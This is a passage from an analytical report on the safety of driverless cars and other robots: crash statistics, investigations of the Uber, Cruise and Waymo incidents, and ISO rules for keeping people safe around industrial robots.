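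*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares driverless cars with human drivers by the types of crash each group has, which doesn't require mileage data. Jang used a language model to sort crash reports from all operators into the categories of a national sample of police-reported crashes. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across the path of an oncoming one was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. The share of single-vehicle crashes was also much smaller. This agrees with *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo researchers, which covered 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction at intersections.

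In the more serious rear-end crashes, automated cars hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind, while for human drivers the two numbers are equal. This could simply be because automated cars brake so abruptly that people hit them more often. But Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40 per cent less often per mile than they rear-ended human-driven cars, although the uncertainty interval just includes no difference.

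Jang also found that driverless cars were often stationary when a crash happened. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, 65 per cent of the driverless cars were standing still at impact, compared with 6 per cent of human-driven vehicles in the same position. The reports don't show whether the driverless cars had detected the danger and stopped, or had stopped somewhere awkward and other drivers misjudged the gap.

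The companies write the reports themselves, and their wording can affect any analysis that relies on the text. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle was the striking vehicle, but the language model classified only seven of these correctly because it tended to follow the operator's description. Jang therefore used the recorded contact points for his rear-end crash figures.

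### Objections to the comparison

Waymo chooses where it drives, and none of its five cities gets much snow. Its comparison also leaves out freeways. California has since banned Waymo's taxis from freeways after a string of incidents, and the company has suspended all freeway driving, according to CBS News' *Miami police cruiser and Waymo collide, sending 1 to the hospital*. Tesla, which also runs robotaxis in Austin, stops them at 11 p.m., and Elon Musk said the company was still working to avoid running over pets that are hard to see in the dark.

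The human benchmark comes from the same cities, so mild weather doesn't give Waymo an unfair advantage. Because of that weather, though, the results can't be applied to a snowy city. Time of day may put Waymo at a disadvantage. In Teoh and colleagues' sample, 41 per cent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 per cent of human drivers' crashes, possibly because taxis do more of their work at night. Neither study could correct for this.

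The cars also drive only on roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). A detailed map shows where kerbs and traffic lights are, but not that a child is about to run out between two parked vans. The record therefore shows how well a robot can respond to moving people in a place already mapped. This limitation matters less for a hospital robot, which works in familiar corridors, than for a robot just unpacked in an unfamiliar house.

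Waymo's staff can remotely answer a car's questions when it meets something unusual, and some critics suspect that people are doing the difficult driving by remote control. The company says an outside audit found that its remote assistance follows good industry practice. This help may well keep a car out of trouble at a closed road, but it is unlikely to save a child who runs in front of the car, because at 50 km/h the car travels 14 metres for every second the remote worker takes to understand the scene.

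Waymo also analyses its own data, and every comparison of crash rates, including the one by Teoh and colleagues, relies on its mileage figures. Insurance claims are a useful check because claimants have good reason to report crashes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study that the reinsurer Swiss Re conducted with Waymo, covering 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars. Property damage claims were 88 per cent less frequent than for human drivers, and injury claims were 92 per cent less frequent.

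The same study partly addresses another objection, that the average human driver is too easy to beat because the average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. Compared only with drivers of newer cars, which have modern driver assistance, Waymo's reductions were still 86 and 90 per cent. Critics quoted by Infobae suspect that the comparison mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo replies that such braking prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which are only about a quarter of all crashes, so it can't explain a 96 per cent reduction at intersections. But there is still no good estimate of how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can say how Waymo compares with them.

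Empty taxis also lower the injury figures, since nobody inside can be hurt. About half the driverless cars in the federal reports had no passengers. Jang estimates that this accounts for roughly 42 per cent of the difference in how often a crash injures someone. It explains much less of the difference in crash rates. Airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set them off were also 82 per cent rarer for Waymo.

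Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that totals like these can serve as publicity and hide unusual failures and traffic jams. He is right that the average can be low even if there are a few strange and avoidable crashes. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, concludes only that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

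### How many miles it takes to say anything about deaths

Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths. Deaths are rare even with human drivers, so 271 million miles is not enough for a statistically significant result.

Suppose a fleet causes deaths at an average rate of r per mile. The chance that it drives n miles without any is

e^(−rn)

The highest rate that still leaves a 5 per cent chance of a clean record is the one where e^(−rn) = 0.05. That gives rn ≈ 3, so

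95% upper bound on r ≈ 3/n

A fleet that has driven some distance without a death may still have a true average of three deaths over that distance. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

In the first half of 2026, the US had 1.02 road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*. A driverless fleet would have to drive about 294 million miles (3 ÷ 1.02 × 100 million) without a single death to show that its rate is no higher than this, and 588 million to show that its rate is at most half as high. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) gives a rate of 1.10 for all of 2025, and showing that a fleet is no worse than that would take 273 million miles without a death.

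Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation did this calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016) and got 275 million miles, which they estimated would take 100 test cars about 12 and a half years of driving day and night. Waymo now drives about 50 million miles every three months.

Teoh and colleagues found no deaths in the 50 million miles they studied. By the rule of three, the true death rate could still have been as high as 6 per 100 million miles, nearly six times the national rate, so the absence of deaths was weak evidence of safety.

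Waymo's record now includes fatal crashes. The Los Angeles Times describes two, in San Francisco and Arizona, in which a Waymo was involved but did not appear to be at fault. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports a third, in Dallas in August 2026, in which a car struck a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane. Dallas is not one of the five cities in Waymo's comparison.

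Such crashes belong in the count because the figures for human drivers also include many fatal crashes in which the driver was blameless. With two deaths instead of none, the upper bound rises from 3/n to about 6.3/n, which is 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles when n is 271.3 million miles.

Data from Teoh and colleagues allow a better comparison than the national rate, which includes freeways and counts each death once even if several vehicles were involved. On ordinary roads in Waymo's four cities at the time, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes, and they are known to have been in two. Even at the human rate, two or fewer would occur by chance about 6 per cent of the time.

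That is encouraging but falls just short of the usual standard of proof. The cities and years don't match exactly, and if the newspapers missed one death, the result would be noticeably weaker. The evidence on injuries is much stronger.

### Industrial arms

The figures for factory robots mostly concern a different kind of failure. In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (2023), Larry Layne of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health identified 41 deaths over 26 years from the national register of workplace deaths. More than 4,000 people die of injuries at work in the country every year. Stationary robots were involved in 83 per cent of the robot-related deaths. In 78 per cent, a robot moving under its own power struck the person, often during maintenance.

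A typical industrial arm of that period repeated a fixed sequence of movements behind a fence. If a technician climbed in to free a jammed part without cutting the power, and the arm started its next cycle, the failure was in the guarding or in the procedure that should have kept the arm switched off. Better prediction of human movement would not have helped, because the arm had no sensors to detect people.

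Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) studied less extreme cases in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*. They searched the severe-injury reports of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, for 2015 to 2022. Employers have to file one when a worker loses an eye or a body part or goes into hospital. The search found 77 accidents:

| Type of robot | Accidents | Injuries | Most common injuries |
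|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 54 | 66 | Amputated fingers, fractures of the head and torso |
| Mobile | 23 | 27 | Fractures of the legs and feet |

The 23 accidents with mobile robots are more relevant to situational awareness, since these machines share the floor with people and usually have some means of detecting them. But a broken foot may result from a blind spot, a bad forecast, a worn brake or someone stepping backwards into a robot that was already stopping. The employers' descriptions are often only a few sentences long, which is rarely enough to identify the cause.

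Both counts are probably too low. A keyword search misses reports that use "machine" or "palletiser" instead of "robot", and the OSHA reports leave out states that run their own safety programmes, including California.

A more basic problem is that nobody records how many hours people spend near robots. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work worldwide in 2024, but a fenced arm may run all year with hardly anyone in reach. Suppose 1,000 arms each run for 6,000 hours a year, and a technician works inside each fence for 20 of those hours. If one technician is injured that year, that is one injury per 6 million hours of operation, which sounds very safe, but one per 20,000 hours of work within a robot's reach, a rate 300 times higher.

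### Warehouse robots

Warehouses have better data on injuries, but most of those injuries have little to do with collisions. Amazon has more than a million robots, many of which carry shelves of goods to workers at fixed stations. The investigative news organisation Reveal reported in 2020 that serious injuries were over 50 per cent more common at Amazon warehouses with robots than at those without. This is probably because workers who no longer walk between shelves may have to pick several times as many items an hour, which wears out their backs and shoulders sooner.

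Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran reached a more mixed conclusion in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, which compared Amazon warehouses and found that robots were associated with about 40 per cent fewer severe injuries and 77 per cent more minor ones. The two analyses classified injuries differently, which may explain part of the conflict. Neither is evidence about how well the robots track people, because a robot could predict everyone's path perfectly and still set a pace that hurts the person at the end of the line.

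### Delivery robots and humanoids

Delivery robots on pavements are much more like the hospital robot, since they move at walking pace among children, dogs and people on crutches, so they should be a very informative test of situational awareness. But NHTSA's reporting order covers motor vehicles on public roads, so it doesn't apply to most of them, and OSHA's reports cover workers, not passers-by. The public mostly gets companies' delivery totals and news stories about single collisions. Even a total of several million deliveries doesn't show how long the robots spent near people, or how often somebody had to jump out of the way.

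Humanoid robots have an even shorter record. The OSHA study ends in 2022, when few workplaces used them, and companies kept many of the first ones in areas without people. A clean record there reflects success in keeping people and robots apart, so it isn't evidence that a robot would notice somebody walking behind it.

Even a clean record among people would be weak evidence of safety at first. Suppose 100 humanoids each work 2,000 hours in a year, always with one person nearby, and nobody is hurt. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 3 injuries per 200,000 hours, the hours that 100 full-time employees work in a year. American private employers reported 2.4 injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in 2023, from all causes. So the company still couldn't rule out that its robots alone were injuring people more often than everything else in an ordinary workplace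 combined.

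## Accident investigations: what the robot saw, predicted and did

Investigators can rarely tell from crash totals why a particular robot hit someone, but they can sometimes find out from its logs. A driverless car's logs record what its software detected, how it classified each object, where it predicted the object would go and what commands it sent to the brakes. Investigators can then check, in order, whether the software detected the person, correctly interpreted the situation, predicted what would happen next and acted in time.

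Few robot accidents have been investigated in detail. In April 2026, *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*, from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, listed only two completed cases, both years old. In one, a lorry reversed into a shuttle that had stopped on a street in Las Vegas. The other was a death in Tempe, Arizona, and the report on it is probably still the best public account of how a robot failed to predict a person's movements.

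### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 mph (72 km/h), and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. There was no crosswalk where the woman was crossing, from the car's left to its right. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away. From then on, the car tracked her mainly with lidar, a laser scanner.

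The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists how the software classified her and where it expected her to go:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
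| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and whenever the classification changed, it stopped using her earlier positions. Speed can't be calculated from a single position, so the software usually treated her as stationary. If the classification then stayed the same for a few tenths of a second, the software could use her recent positions again, but it combined them with a typical goal for that kind of object. Vehicles and bicycles usually travel along their lane, so it predicted that she would too, although she was walking across the lane.

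Like π0.5 at the conveyor belt, Uber's software failed to use motion that its sensors had captured. But Uber's software could calculate speed, and its engineers had designed it to discard the history it needed to do so.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer past the pedestrian on the right. That would have been reasonable for a stationary object, but she was walking to the right. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software calculated that she was in the car's path, and it could no longer steer around her.

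The car was now about 22 metres from her. The software treated this as an emergency because avoiding her would have required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than Uber allowed. In an emergency, it delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The software did not sound an alert when the delay began.

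When that second ended, the car still couldn't avoid the woman within its braking limits. Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to make a collision less severe, so the software sounded an alert and planned to slow the car gently. The car hit her at 39 mph.

Removing the one-second wait alone would not have saved the pedestrian. By a rough calculation, a car that began braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within Uber's braking limits, would still have hit her at more than 30 mph. To stop in time under the same limits, it had to start braking a little over two seconds before impact. By then the sensors had been detecting her for more than three seconds, so a forecast that simply extended her path across the road could have given the car enough time to stop.

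Harder braking might have saved her even with the late forecast. The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes were not designed to prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system would have started to brake 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software detected the emergency. In 17 of the simulations the car missed her, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. However, Volvo was assessing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

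Uber relied on the operator to make up for all these weaknesses. She looked down towards her phone for five of the last six seconds before the crash, and for about a third of the whole drive. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and named her distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one, Fortune (2019) reports.

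After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even if a collision is unavoidable. According to Fortune, the company told the NTSB that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. This is Uber's own estimate, but it is plausible because the sensors had already detected the woman by then.

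### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi in the next lane. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, according to Smart Cities Dive, and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, and dragged her about 6 metres underneath it. She survived with injuries.

The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the crash for Cruise's owner, General Motors, and found that the software had tracked both the woman and the Nissan correctly before the impact (Axios, *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*, 2024). The serious errors came afterwards. According to Carrier Management (2024), the software failed to locate the woman, misidentified the part of the car that had hit her, and had the car's own position wrong. It classified the crash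 as a side impact and directed the car to pull over when it should have made an emergency stop.

The third error is unusual because localisation was not the main problem in any of the other cases here. Losing track of the woman was more dangerous. A car's sensors mostly point outwards, so they can easily lose a person underneath. The software needed what Bavle and colleagues call accumulated comprehension. It had tracked her in front of the car moments earlier, and nothing indicated that she had walked away.

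Faster computing would not have helped, because the Cruise car had already stopped and had enough time. It would have done much less harm if it had waited for somebody to check the scene. Cruise had programmed its cars to clear the road after some collisions, which is often sensible because a stopped car can cause another crash. According to NHTSA's summary of the case, the company acknowledged in the recall that followed that its cars might pull over "instead of remaining stationary".

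A report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials the next day. Cruise's representatives did not mention the dragging because they meant to let a video show it, but in three of the meetings a poor internet connection probably prevented officials from seeing the whole video clearly. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars.

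Quinn Emanuel, which was working for Cruise and General Motors, interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors but no regulators, and did not assess whether the cars were safe. Stanford CIS (2024), a university centre that studies technology law, points out that the published version of Exponent's analysis is heavily redacted and that the firm often works for defendants. The public therefore has a credible list of what went wrong, but no timeline as detailed as the one for Tempe to check it against.

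### Waymo and the school buses

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign on an arm. Other drivers must stop and wait until the lights go off and the arm folds back. In autumn 2025, several Waymo taxis slowed or stopped for a bus, then drove past while its signals were still on. One did so as a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

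Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's software includes a rule that the car should not hold up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The rule had caused no such trouble until August 2025, when Waymo released an update that changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes treated the waiting taxi as blocking the bus and drove on to clear the road.

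The car detected the bus and at first responded correctly, but then acted on a bad prediction. The bus was staying put because children were getting on or off. An update to a forecasting model can improve its predictions overall and still introduce an error like this, because stopped school buses are a tiny share of what a taxi encounters.

Waymo first recorded the behaviour on 22 September, and its engineers identified the cause in October. By 17 November the company had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that staying stopped for a school bus now takes priority over getting out of its way. Waymo reported 12 police citations related to the fault and no collisions. It said its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus.

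*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the Austin school district in Texas had counted 23 violations by late January 2026, some of them after the update. At least one had a different cause. On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo taxi stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a question to a remote worker in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker incorrectly answered no, and the taxi drove past the bus. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), also notes that five other vehicles passed the same bus.

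In that case the taxi had stopped and could safely have waited longer. It passed the bus because a person working remotely misread the scene and the software accepted that person's answer. The earlier repair could not have prevented this, even if it worked perfectly.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's update was adequate. According to Claims Journal, most of the incidents the regulator knows of occurred after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026 (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, The Straits Times, 2026). If the update didn't fix the problem, the later incidents should have the same cause as those in autumn 2025. If remote workers gave a series of wrong answers, Waymo would need better training or a different procedure.

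### The power cut

Remote workers were also involved when Waymo's taxis stalled on 20 December 2025. A power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and left traffic lights dark across the city. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of taxis standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat a junction with a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. On one day, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many sent requests at once that a backlog formed. Cars that waited too long for an answer added to the congestion.

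Long delays build up when questions arrive even slightly faster than the remote team can answer them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 36 questions arrive each minute and the team can answer 30. After half an hour, 180 cars are waiting, and the next one will wait six minutes. The waiting cars also block each other. Stanford CIS describes this happening with taxis, and suggests that remote assistance may struggle to clear such a jam if it treats every car separately, because some cars have to move before others can.

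By Waymo's account, its cars perceived the scene correctly and mostly interpreted it correctly. They could interpret a dark traffic signal, but sometimes had to request remote confirmation before acting. Waymo had introduced this precaution when its fleet was smaller, and it had worked during smaller power cuts. Faster replies to the requests would have helped, but faster computers in the cars would not have. Waymo eventually suspended the service and said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

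### The child in Santa Monica

Reaction time mattered in a crash near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. A nine-year-old girl got out of a car in a queue, walked to the front of the car, and hurried across the road between it and the large SUV ahead. An empty Waymo taxi was approaching in the opposite lane at 17 mph. It braked, hit her and stopped almost immediately, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). She had minor injuries.

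Waymo says its software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and that the taxi had slowed to less than 6 mph when it hit her. The company also says, Blad reports, that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to its peer-reviewed model. If both braked at 8 m/s², the taxi would have had to start braking about a quarter of a second before the human to produce that difference. A computer could plausibly react that much sooner, and this probably spared the girl a worse injury.

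But driving slightly slower would have helped even more. By the braking formula given earlier, slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes a distance proportional to 17² − 6² = 253, while stopping from 15 mph takes only 15² = 225 in the same units. On Waymo's figures, then, a taxi travelling at 15 mph would have stopped just short of the girl if she had come out at the same distance. The speed limit was 25 mph where the taxi hit her, but 15 mph about 12 metres before that point.

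The software could not forecast the girl's path while she was out of sight, but it could have allowed for a child appearing, since the school day was starting and cars were queued outside. The playroom door in the hospital corridor poses the same problem. NHTSA is investigating whether the taxi was cautious enough for a place with young pedestrians and whether it kept to the speed limits.

By September 2026, the NTSB had not issued final reports on this crash or the Austin bus incident. When the agency opened the Austin investigation in January, it said it could take 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses in Texas*. Until the reports are issued, much of the explanation of what the taxis' software did comes from Waymo.

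### The humanoid that kicked a child

A widely shared video from June 2026 shows a humanoid robot in a clown wig kicking a small boy in the stomach at a public show in China's Xinjiang region. The robot, a G1 made by the Chinese company Unitree, weighs about 32 kilograms. The boy doubled over and fell but was not seriously injured, according to *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026).

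The article is mostly a string of jokes about the video. Its subheading says that engineers described the robot as working "as intended", but the text below never identifies these engineers or explains what they meant. It doesn't mention whether somebody was controlling the robot remotely, either. This matters because there are at least three possible explanations:

- An operator could have triggered the kick without noticing the boy or realising how far the leg would reach.
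- The robot could have been running a fixed routine, with its software correcting its balance but taking no account of the people around it.
- Its software could have been supposed to avoid people and have failed to detect the boy, or have misjudged where he was.

Only the third would be a failure of the robot's situational awareness. In the first, the operator's awareness failed, and in the second, the routine was built without any. One of the first two seems more likely, because a spinning kick is typical choreography and robots at shows commonly perform rehearsed movements that an operator starts. The video can't show which one happened, because all three would look the same. The robot's command log would help, along with a record of whether the routine was using camera or lidar data.

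If the robot took no account of people, its reaction speed was irrelevant, and it would have made the same kick with a faster processor. The organisers could have prevented the injury by keeping the audience out of the robot's reach, as factories keep workers away from industrial arms.

### Where each case went wrong

| Case | Perceived | Understood | Projected | Acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Detected the woman 5.6 s before impact | Never classified her as a pedestrian | Stationary, or moving along the next lane | Held back the brakes, then planned to slow gently |
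| Cruise, after the impact | Lost track of the woman | Classified the crash as a side impact | Did not foresee harm from moving | Pulled over |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Detected the bus | Concluded that the car was in its way | Misjudged what the bus would do | Stopped, then drove past |
| School bus, 12 January | Detected the bus | Remote worker misread the signals | No known error | Stopped, then drove past |
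| Power cut | Detected the dark signals | Usually correct, sometimes needed confirmation | No known error | Waited too long |
| Santa Monica | Detected the girl as she emerged | No known error | May not have allowed for a hidden child | Braked, but too late to avoid her |
| Humanoid | Possibly only its own balance | Unknown | Unknown | Kicked |

The cars' sensors nearly always detected the relevant person or object, at least at first. Most of the failures came later, when the software or a remote worker had to work out what was happening. Even the Cruise taxi tracked the woman properly until it hit her. Failures at different stages can also combine. In Tempe, the car made its forecast late and then braked weakly. Hard braking might still have saved the woman, and the weak braking would have mattered much less if the forecast had been good.

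Faster computation would clearly have helped only in Santa Monica, where the taxi already seems to have reacted faster than a person. The Tempe software reached the right conclusion too late, even though it was updating its forecast several times a second. If it had run twice as fast with the same rules, it would still have discarded the woman's tracking history. The Cruise taxi and the taxis at the school buses did harm or broke the law by moving when they should have stayed still.

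The designers had good reasons for most of the harmful rules. Uber wanted to avoid needless emergency braking, Cruise wanted its cars to clear the road after a crash, and Waymo wanted its taxis to make way for buses and request help in uncertain situations. Each rule then applied in a situation its designers hadn't properly considered. This sort of fault is hard to find by testing a policy's reaction time, or even its average forecast error, because the software is working as designed.

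Managers also removed or omitted protections that could have limited the damage. Uber took the second operator out of its cars and ran them without Volvo's emergency braking. Waymo kept a confirmation procedure from its early days but didn't have enough staff to carry it out during a citywide power cut. These decisions explain much of what happened, but the software was also at fault. A second operator might have saved the woman killed in Tempe, but the car would still have failed to predict that she would keep crossing the road.

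### Accidents that did not happen

Investigations begin after something has gone wrong, so nobody writes a report when a self-driving taxi predicts that a pedestrian will step out and slows down. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the fatal crash, but the accident report can't show how often the same software had handled someone crossing the road, or how often a pedestrian had noticed the car and stepped back.

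This makes investigated cases a poor guide to which faults are most common. Suppose slow reactions cause 1,000 incidents a year in which the other person jumps aside, and wrong forecasts cause ten incidents, one of them fatal. Investigators will examine the fatal one and correctly conclude that the forecast was wrong, but someone who reads only their report could easily think that slow reactions hardly matter. The small role of computing speed in these cases is therefore only weak evidence that it matters little for robots in general, particularly those that run large models such as π0.5, since none of the cases is known to involve such a robot.

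Accident reports show the harm a safety rule contributes to more readily than the harm it prevents. Uber's one-second wait before emergency braking may have prevented many needless stops. Other vehicles rear-ended Uber's test cars 25 times between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, so the company had some reason to worry about braking abruptly. The NTSB's figures don't show whether sudden braking caused those crashes, or how many more there would have been without the wait.

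The school buses are a partial exception, because their cameras record violations even when nobody gets hurt. But the cameras belong to particular school districts, and the public doesn't know how many times Waymo's taxis stopped correctly in those districts. The company says only that its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week across the United States. For the public to compare the taxis with human drivers, or to tell whether the November update helped, Waymo would have to publish monthly counts of its school bus encounters in Austin and of those in which a car moved off too soon.

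## Safeguards: what protects people when a robot misjudges

Factories have long protected people from robots without relying on the robots to interpret their surroundings correctly. A robot arm that can't tell a person from a pallet is still safe to work near if a fence keeps people out, or if a simple sensor stops the arm whenever anything comes close.

The main rules for protecting people when a robot misjudges are in ISO 10218, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) safety standard for industrial robots. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the standard's 2011 and 2025 editions. The 2011 edition only briefly listed ways for people and robots to share a space. The 2025 edition includes most of ISO/TS 15066, a separate 2016 specification that gave the calculations for these.

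A fence is the simplest safeguard because it requires no prediction and needs only a sensor to detect whether the gate is open. But it doesn't protect a technician who has climbed inside, as the deaths during maintenance show, and it prevents people and robots from working on the same thing. When they need to work together, the standard offers two main options: the robot can keep its distance from people, or it can move gently enough that a collision does little harm.

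Neither set of rules was written for the hospital robot, so the examples below start in a factory. The first part of the standard (ISO, 2025) excludes healthcare robots, service robots in places open to the public, and consumer products.

### Keeping a distance

Speed and separation monitoring makes a robot slow down as a person approaches and stop before the person can reach it. The distance it has to keep is

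S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S_h is how far the person can walk before the robot has stopped, v_h(T_r + T_s), where v_h is the person's speed, T_r the safety system's reaction time and T_s the braking time.
- S_r is how far the robot moves before it starts braking, v_r·T_r, where v_r is its speed towards the person.
- S_s is the robot's braking distance.
- C allows for a hand or arm that gets past the sensor before the sensor registers it.
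- Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) gives realistic values for a small arm: a robot speed of 0.3 metres per second, 0.08 seconds to react, 0.15 seconds to stop, 8 centimetres for C and 2 centimetres for each measurement error. If a person moves at 0.8 metres per second and the arm brakes evenly, the required distance is about 35 centimetres. But ISO 13855, the standard for positioning safety sensors, assumes faster movement, at 1.6 metres per second for someone walking and 2 for a reaching hand. At that hand speed, the same arm needs about 63 centimetres.

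Suppose a larger arm moves at 1 metre per second and brakes at 5 m/s², a person walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second, and C and the measurement errors add up to 30 centimetres. Every additional 0.1 seconds of reaction time then adds 26 centimetres to the required separation, because the person and the robot both keep moving.

The arm can also work closer to people by slowing down. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) solves the formula for the highest permitted speed at a distance S:

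v_max = √(v_h² + (aT_r)² + 2a(S − C)) − aT_r − v_h

where a is the braking rate and C now includes the measurement errors. Suppose a worker stands 1.5 metres from the arm for a third of the shift and is far away for the rest, and that the arm's output is proportional to its speed.

| Reaction time | Distance needed at full speed | Speed allowed with the worker at 1.5 m | Output over the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
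| 0.1 s | 0.98 m | 1 m/s (full speed) | 100% |
| 0.5 s | 2.02 m | 0.46 m/s | 82% |
| 1.2 s | 3.84 m | 0 | 67% |

A circle with the largest of these distances as its radius covers about 15 times as much floor as one with the smallest.

The reaction time in this formula is that of the system that detects the person. If that system is a laser scanner connected to its own safety controller, a policy that takes 1.2 seconds to react doesn't enlarge the zone. The scanner also doesn't have to recognise people, since it only measures the distance to the nearest thing in its field. This is a strong reason to keep detection separate from the policy.

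The formula causes a lot of unnecessary slowing because it assumes the worker is about to walk straight at the robot, even if she is walking past it. Engineers can recover some of the lost time by arranging the zones better. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) proposes tracking where people spend their time and redrawing the zones accordingly. The robot stands still when someone is in the inner zone, and its speed rises evenly to normal across the outer one. A good forecast of the worker's movements could recover more time, but her safety would then depend on that forecast.

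### Limiting the force of a collision

Power and force limiting allows contact between the robot and a person. The standard distinguishes between a brief blow, after which the body part can move away, and clamping, which traps it, for example between the robot's arm and a table. Hartmann and colleagues note that the standard lists force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body, carried over from the 2016 specification, and now requires installers to measure the forces and pressures of contact.

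*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* gives the resulting speed limit as

v_max = (F_max / √k) · √(1/m_r + 1/m_h)

where F_max is the permitted force, k the stiffness of the body part, m_r the moving mass of the robot and m_h the effective mass of the body part. For a brief blow to the chest, the 2016 specification allows 280 newtons and assumes a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a mass of 40 kilograms. An arm with a moving mass of 10 kilograms may then travel at 0.63 metres per second, and one of 40 kilograms at 0.40. If the chest can be trapped, the permitted force is only half as large.

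This method can protect a person within reach even if the robot hasn't detected them, which none of the others can do. But the robot has to move slowly, and even a low force can injure someone if the robot is holding a knife, because a sharp edge concentrates the pressure. The limits also come from tests on healthy adults, so they may not be safe for a child whose head is level with the gripper. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that separation monitoring or physical separation will often remain the better choice for faster robots.

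### Monitors that overrule the policy

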